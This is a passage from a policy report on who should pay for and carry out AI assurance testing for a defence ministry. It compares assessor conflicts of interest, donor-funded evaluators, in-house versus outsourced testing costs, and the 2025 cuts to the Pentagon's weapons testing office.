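Payment is only part of the explanation. According to the Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021), the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance had contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. An outside assessor working from the same incomplete information might also have missed the danger.

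FAA officials were not always independent of Boeing either, although the government paid their salaries. The House committee's staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the aircraft's recertification after the crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

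In July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). For about ten months before that, Boeing and government inspectors had taken weekly turns issuing them, and the FAA said the two groups reached similar findings. This is evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do the job, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The certificates also cover individual aircraft ready for delivery, which are easier to check than a new design with unfamiliar software.

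### A buyer may want a pass too

The same condition applies when the buyer pays. If the drone's project manager chooses the assessor and will miss a deadline if the classifier fails the assessment, the assessor risks losing future orders by reporting the fault. *R* could then be as large as when the supplier pays. The ministry as a whole loses if the drone fails at sea, but the manager may have moved to another post by then.

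The ministry could reduce this pressure by letting the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre choose and pay the assessor, and by sending the report simultaneously to the project team and the official who approves the project. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to both the plant and the regulator. The experience of the FAA's experts suggests that direct delivery would not protect an assessor from a senior official who also wanted the drone in service.

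An assessor whose only customer is the ministry risks all its income if it displeases the ministry, and it has no other clients whose trust it must keep. A guaranteed contract helps because the next payment does not depend on the next result. If the ministry commits to three years of work, an assessor that honestly fails a system in the first year loses no income immediately, though the pressure will return as renewal approaches. The ministry could reduce that pressure further by giving the renewal decision to people outside the projects that the assessor has tested.

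A buyer may occasionally want a system to fail its assessment, for example when a ministry could use a harsh report to leave a contract or negotiate a lower price. Re-checks and planted faults should therefore test for false alarms as well as false passes, and the developer should be able to challenge the evidence.

### Investors and takeovers

Investors can influence an assessor without paying for tests. A venture fund that owns shares in both a drone's developer and its assessor would profit if the drone passed. An investor with no stake in the developer may still press the assessor to keep a large client, especially just before the next funding round. Investment can also protect an assessor, because a firm with enough cash to operate for two years can survive losing a client.

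A company that sells AI may buy all or part of an assessor. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion (£10.6 billion) for 49% of Scale AI, one of the 79 companies on the Pentagon's testing agreements. The Pentagon had also chosen Scale AI in 2024 to develop ways of testing large language models for military use. Meta makes its models available to American defence agencies, so Scale AI could end up testing a product from its biggest shareholder or from one of Meta's rivals. Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control, but Scale AI's chief executive left to join Meta as part of the deal.

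Security companies have bought firms that test AI models. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI and F5 acquired CalypsoAI. The venture arm of Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, had already invested in CalypsoAI. In January 2026, the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI company that had worked for the AI Security Institute and defence customers.

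There is no public evidence that any of these deals changed a test result, but they can increase the amount of money that depends on one. Suppose a new owner expects £5 million in profit from selling AI to the ministry, and its assurance subsidiary finds a fault that would lose the sale. Reporting the fault would then put £5 million at risk, rather than a client worth £300,000. If hiding it carried a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed £100 million for the expected loss to outweigh the profit. However, a large owner has more to lose than a start-up and can fund an assessor between contracts, so a takeover might make the firm more independent of its clients.

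The ministry could deal with much of this in its contracts. It could require assessors to declare their owners and main investors, forbid them to test products made by a related company or its direct competitors, and reserve the right to end the contract after a takeover. But there are few cleared assessors, so each exclusion would make the shortage worse.

### Evaluators that take no fees from developers

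Some evaluators avoid the problem of client fees by relying on donations. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what advanced AI models can do, has made a practice of not charging developers for its evaluations. Its donations include about $17 million (£12.6 million) raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large philanthropic gifts. It has, however, accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies.

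Donations remove the fees from *R* but leave its other parts. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine a model can lose that permission after a critical report, and then it cannot do the work its donors are paying for. A defence buyer could solve this more easily than a donor can, by writing the assessor's right of access into the contract with the developer, so that the assessor would not depend on the developer's money or goodwill.

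Donors' preferences are more likely to affect what an evaluator studies than whether a particular product passes. A foundation worried about the most capable AI models may pay generously for research on them but have no interest in whether a small classifier can recognise a fishing boat in the rain. The ministry could benefit from any test methods the evaluator published, but it would still need someone to test the drone.

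## Whether government should do the work itself

The ministry could employ the testers itself, so it would not have to decide who pays an outside assessor. Karner and colleagues report that one organisation in Britain's intelligence community already has its own staff review AI models, trace where they came from and audit them, and uses outside tools only for some specialist tests. If every defence and security body could do this at a reasonable cost, the government would have little reason to spend public money on keeping assurance firms in business.

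### The case for in-house assurance

Britain's security agencies adopted AI before most of government. They built their own assurance teams because they had staff who could check it and the outside market was very new. One official told Karner and colleagues that the national security sector now generally does AI assurance well. Few outsiders can check that opinion, but an agency that has reviewed its own models for years has probably learned a lot.

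Secrets are also easier to keep when government does the testing itself. An in-house tester already has the clearance, the secure computer and permission to know where the patrol drone will fly. An outside firm needs all of these, and every extra organisation that holds a copy of a secret model is another place it could be stolen from. Some officials prefer in-house work simply because vetting a new company takes so long.

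Government also builds up knowledge by doing the tests itself. A tester who has watched the drone's classifier fail at dusk will look for the same fault in the next version and in the next supplier's product. When an outside firm does the test, much of that experience leaves with the firm, even if its report is good.

Some officials distrust outside work altogether. They worry about where a contractor's software came from, what data went into it and where the contractor keeps government data. One interviewee thought an assurance process would be neither desirable nor trustworthy if all the development happened "outside of Crown control". A ministry could meet that objection by keeping control of the process, and still hire a firm to run a test.

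### Bailo and its two reviews

GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published one of its own assurance tools, Bailo, as open-source software. Bailo is a central store for AI models and their model cards, which are structured descriptions of what each model is and how it should be used. Every card goes through a technical review and a policy review.

The technical reviewer of the drone's classifier might ask whether the evidence supports the claim that it finds 95% of vessels, and whether anyone tested it in rain. The policy reviewer might ask whether the ministry may lawfully use the labels to steer a patrol. The classifier could pass the technical review but fail the policy review if someone proposed using it to choose targets. When the developer retrained it, the reviewers could use the old card to see what had changed.

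One official called this kind of record-keeping "incredibly helpful" in a highly regulated environment. Because anyone can copy Bailo, it also partly addresses the complaint that in-house assurance keeps knowledge in silos. But the software only organises evidence, so a police force could install it and still have nobody to test its facial recognition or judge the results.

### The case for outside firms

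Several public-sector interviewees told Karner and colleagues that outside assurance was "critical" to defence, which lacks the skills and resources to do everything itself. A firm with a trained team can start at once, whereas a ministry may first have to recruit people and build facilities. The firm also bears the cost of training its staff and the risk that they leave.

The claims about speed and staffing costs came mostly from industry, which would get the work. They are most convincing for models with both civilian and military uses, because a firm may already have tested something similar for a bank or a port. They are weaker for secret systems, where the firm may have to wait for clearances.

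Outside firms also use different methods, so one may find a fault that another would miss. An in-house team that trains its own recruits can pass its blind spots on to them.

An outside firm may depend on the project for its next order, which weakens the argument that outside firms are more independent. A public testing office that reports to someone outside the programme could be more independent.

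### Thirty tests a year

Suppose an in-house team costs £1.5 million a year, plus £20,000 a test for boats, fuel and other direct costs, and an outside firm charges £70,000 a test. Each test the team does saves £50,000, so the team pays for itself at 30 tests a year (£1.5 million ÷ £50,000) and is cheaper above that.

| Tests a year | In-house | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £1.7 million | £0.7 million |
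| 30 | £2.1 million | £2.1 million |
| 50 | £2.5 million | £3.5 million |

A police force that needs two tests a year should clearly buy them. The Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI initiatives, so a single central team could easily run more than 30 tests a year, but if each service hired its own team, each might not.

Clearances lower the break-even point for an in-house team. If the cost of cleared staff and a secure room raises the price of an outside test to £80,000, the team needs only 25 tests to break even. An in-house team therefore has the advantage on cost as well as security for secret work. But its new recruits need clearances too, and the ministry pays their salaries while they wait.

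Specialised systems raise the number of tests a ministry needs to justify having its own team, because that team may not be able to test all of them. Image specialists, for example, may not be able to test a language model. If outside testers have to do a quarter of the ministry's tests, the ministry needs 40 tests a year to give its own team 30.

Idle time is the biggest risk, because the team costs the same in a quiet year. With only 20 tests in a year, each one costs £95,000 on average. The ministry can offset some of this cost by giving idle testers other work, such as drafting requirements. If that work is worth £300,000 a year, the break-even point falls to 24 tests a year.

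Firms also have idle time, and they have to charge for it. A price of £70,000 covers one month of the invented assurance firm's team (£50,000) and the direct costs, but no months without work. If the team were busy for only half the year, the firm would have to charge £120,000 to cover its costs, and an in-house team would then be cheaper above 15 tests. Low outside prices therefore depend on firms having other customers to fill the quiet months.

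On these figures, the official who called internal processes "free resources" was partly right. Once a team exists and has time to spare, the next test costs only £20,000, and the ministry should use the team. But the low cost of an extra test is not a reason to hire a team in the first place.

### Britain's shortage of AI staff

The ministry may not be able to hire the team at any realistic salary. In evidence cited by the House of Commons Defence Committee, the historian Lawrence Freedman said that people from the private sector would have to almost halve their pay to take some important civil service technology jobs. A senior official told MPs that a pay framework for digital staff now offered the median private-sector rate, with up to £18,000 a year extra for some grades. At the median, about half of comparable private jobs would still pay more.

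The experts that defence does have work mainly in DAIC and Dstl, while officials in the front-line commands have the power to buy. The people best able to read a test report may therefore have no say in whether anyone commissions one. The committee also found very little information on which AI skills the ministry thought it needed.

Outsourcing doesn't end the shortage of AI specialists. Many of those in Britain are foreign nationals, which can keep them off sensitive projects whoever employs them. Defence companies also struggle to match civilian salaries, because competition on price limits what they can pay. A firm's main advantage over government is that it can share one specialist among several customers.

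Most of this evidence dates from early 2024, and the ministry has since done more. CSIS describes a training package called "How to buy AI" and a skills framework that is still being developed. The ministry promised a head of AI profession in 2022, but the post was still only planned in 2026. CSIS warns that the ministry may struggle to keep up with assurance in-house as it buys more AI.

### The cut to the Pentagon's testing office

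A government can also build a strong in-house office and then dismantle it. The US Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in combat. The office oversees how the armed forces test their weapons and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. It covers weapons in general, so its history is only indirect evidence about AI.

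In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cut would save more than $300 million (£220 million) a year. According to Military Times (2025), the office had 94 staff, which would make this a cut of about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives higher figures from GAO, the congressional audit office: 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, reduced to 30.

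Losing the 76 civilian staff would have saved the Pentagon only about $23 million of the promised $300 million, even if each had cost $300,000 a year. Most of the rest presumably came from contractors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order ended their support within seven days unless officials successfully asked for a review. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the order included no explanation of how the department had arrived at the 30 posts or the $300 million. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Pentagon had still produced no justification by May 2026.

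Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the cost of fielding faulty weapons would eventually far exceed any saving. That may prove right, but nobody has yet shown it. Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that GAO found a greater risk of hidden faults but did not confirm a case of one reaching troops.

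GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The number of programmes on the office's list fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended, but the workload rose from about 2.5 programmes per civilian employee to almost six. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover types of weapon they didn't know well.

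The loss of the contractors also cut the office's staff off from its raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside non-profit, managed the data under a contract on which work had stopped. An in-house office can therefore depend heavily on an outside body. The same order cut both public posts and outside contracts, which weakens the hope that a contract with an outside firm will be harder to cut than a public post.

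Congress has pushed back with a law for the 2026 fiscal year that requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. By the end of July 2026, however, the office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats were demanding an explanation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the office's deputy directors, access to its annual reports and a repository for test data. The bill's text is dated 8 December, and it is not yet law.

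### Government sets the standard, firms test, government checks

The ministry could also divide the work with industry. One official described to Karner and colleagues an arrangement in which industry assures systems against government criteria and government validates the results. For the drone, DAIC might require the classifier to find 95% of vessels in each of four kinds of weather. An outside firm would collect the sightings and run the tests. Ministry staff would then repeat a sample of the tests using pictures that neither the firm nor the developer had seen, perhaps on the AI Model Arena.

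Under this arrangement, the ministry should insist that risky systems be assessed by a firm other than the developer. If the developer assessed its own product, the ministry's sample would be the only independent check.

Karner and colleagues do not divide the bill, but a reasonable split would be:

| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pass marks and rating the risk | Ministry | Ministry |
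| Development tests, records and repairs | AI developer | AI developer |
| Tests that any customer would want | Outside firm | AI developer |
| Tests for the ministry's own missions | Outside firm | Ministry, from a central budget |
| Training testers and improving tools | Outside firm | Outside firm, from its fees |
| Keeping secret test data and repeating a sample of tests | Ministry | Ministry |
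| Testing the most secret systems | Ministry | Ministry |

The ministry could buy the mission tests through the assurance-as-a-service contracts that CSIS proposes. For secret systems, it would buy only niche tools, as the intelligence agencies do.

This arrangement costs more than a full in-house team when there are many tests. Suppose the ministry employs a small checking team for £500,000 a year, pays firms £70,000 a test and repeats a fifth of the tests at £20,000 each. Forty tests would cost £3.46 million, compared with £2.3 million for the full in-house team. Buying all 40 from firms without a checking team would cost £2.8 million, plus the cost of staff to read the reports.

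Once those people are counted, the full in-house team becomes cheaper than the mixed arrangement at 19 tests a year instead of just above 30, because it can read reports as well as run tests. But an in-house team also needs someone to check its work. If an outside firm repeated a fifth of the team's tests for £70,000 each, the break-even would rise to 25 tests a year.

Above that point, the ministry would be paying extra for specialists it can't recruit, a variety of methods and the ability to handle a sudden rush of work. That could be worth the money while AI staff are so scarce, but it would be poor value for an agency that already has a busy, capable team.

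The ministry could also easily weaken this mixed arrangement by cutting its checking team, which would save about 14% of the £3.46 million. The firms would still deliver their reports, but the team could end up with too few people for the work it oversees, as the US aviation regulator's Boeing office did. The arrangement works only if the ministry protects the budget for its own checkers as firmly as the budget for outside tests.

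### What the buyer must be able to judge

Suppose a firm reports that the drone's classifier found 1,140 of 1,200 vessels, or exactly 95%. An official who looked only at the total would pass it. But if 1,000 of the vessels were in clear weather and the classifier found 980 of those, it found only 160 of the 200 in rain, missing one in five.

The ministry therefore needs at least one person who would ask for the results broken down by weather, check that the sightings were independent, and confirm that the firm had tested the version it is offering. That person should also be able to run the classifier on a sample of the ministry's own pictures. Someone who knows the mission has to judge whether 80% in rain is good enough. Powell and Oswald argue that reviewers need ethical and legal skills as well as technical ones, since an accurate classifier can still be unlawful to use for a particular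 purpose.

A small organisation doesn't need to employ all these people full-time. Powell and Oswald recommend that government centres of AI expertise help national security departments with assurance, and police forces could share reviewers in the same way. But every buyer needs staff who know when to ask for help. CSIS therefore wants basic AI training for all defence procurement officers, including those who buy products in which AI is only a component, and deeper training for those who handle riskier systems.

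CSIS also suggests bringing in specialists from universities and industry for fixed terms. This would fill gaps faster than training, but some specialists would probably come from assurance firms. The ministry would have to keep them away from reports by their past employers and any firm they hoped to join next.
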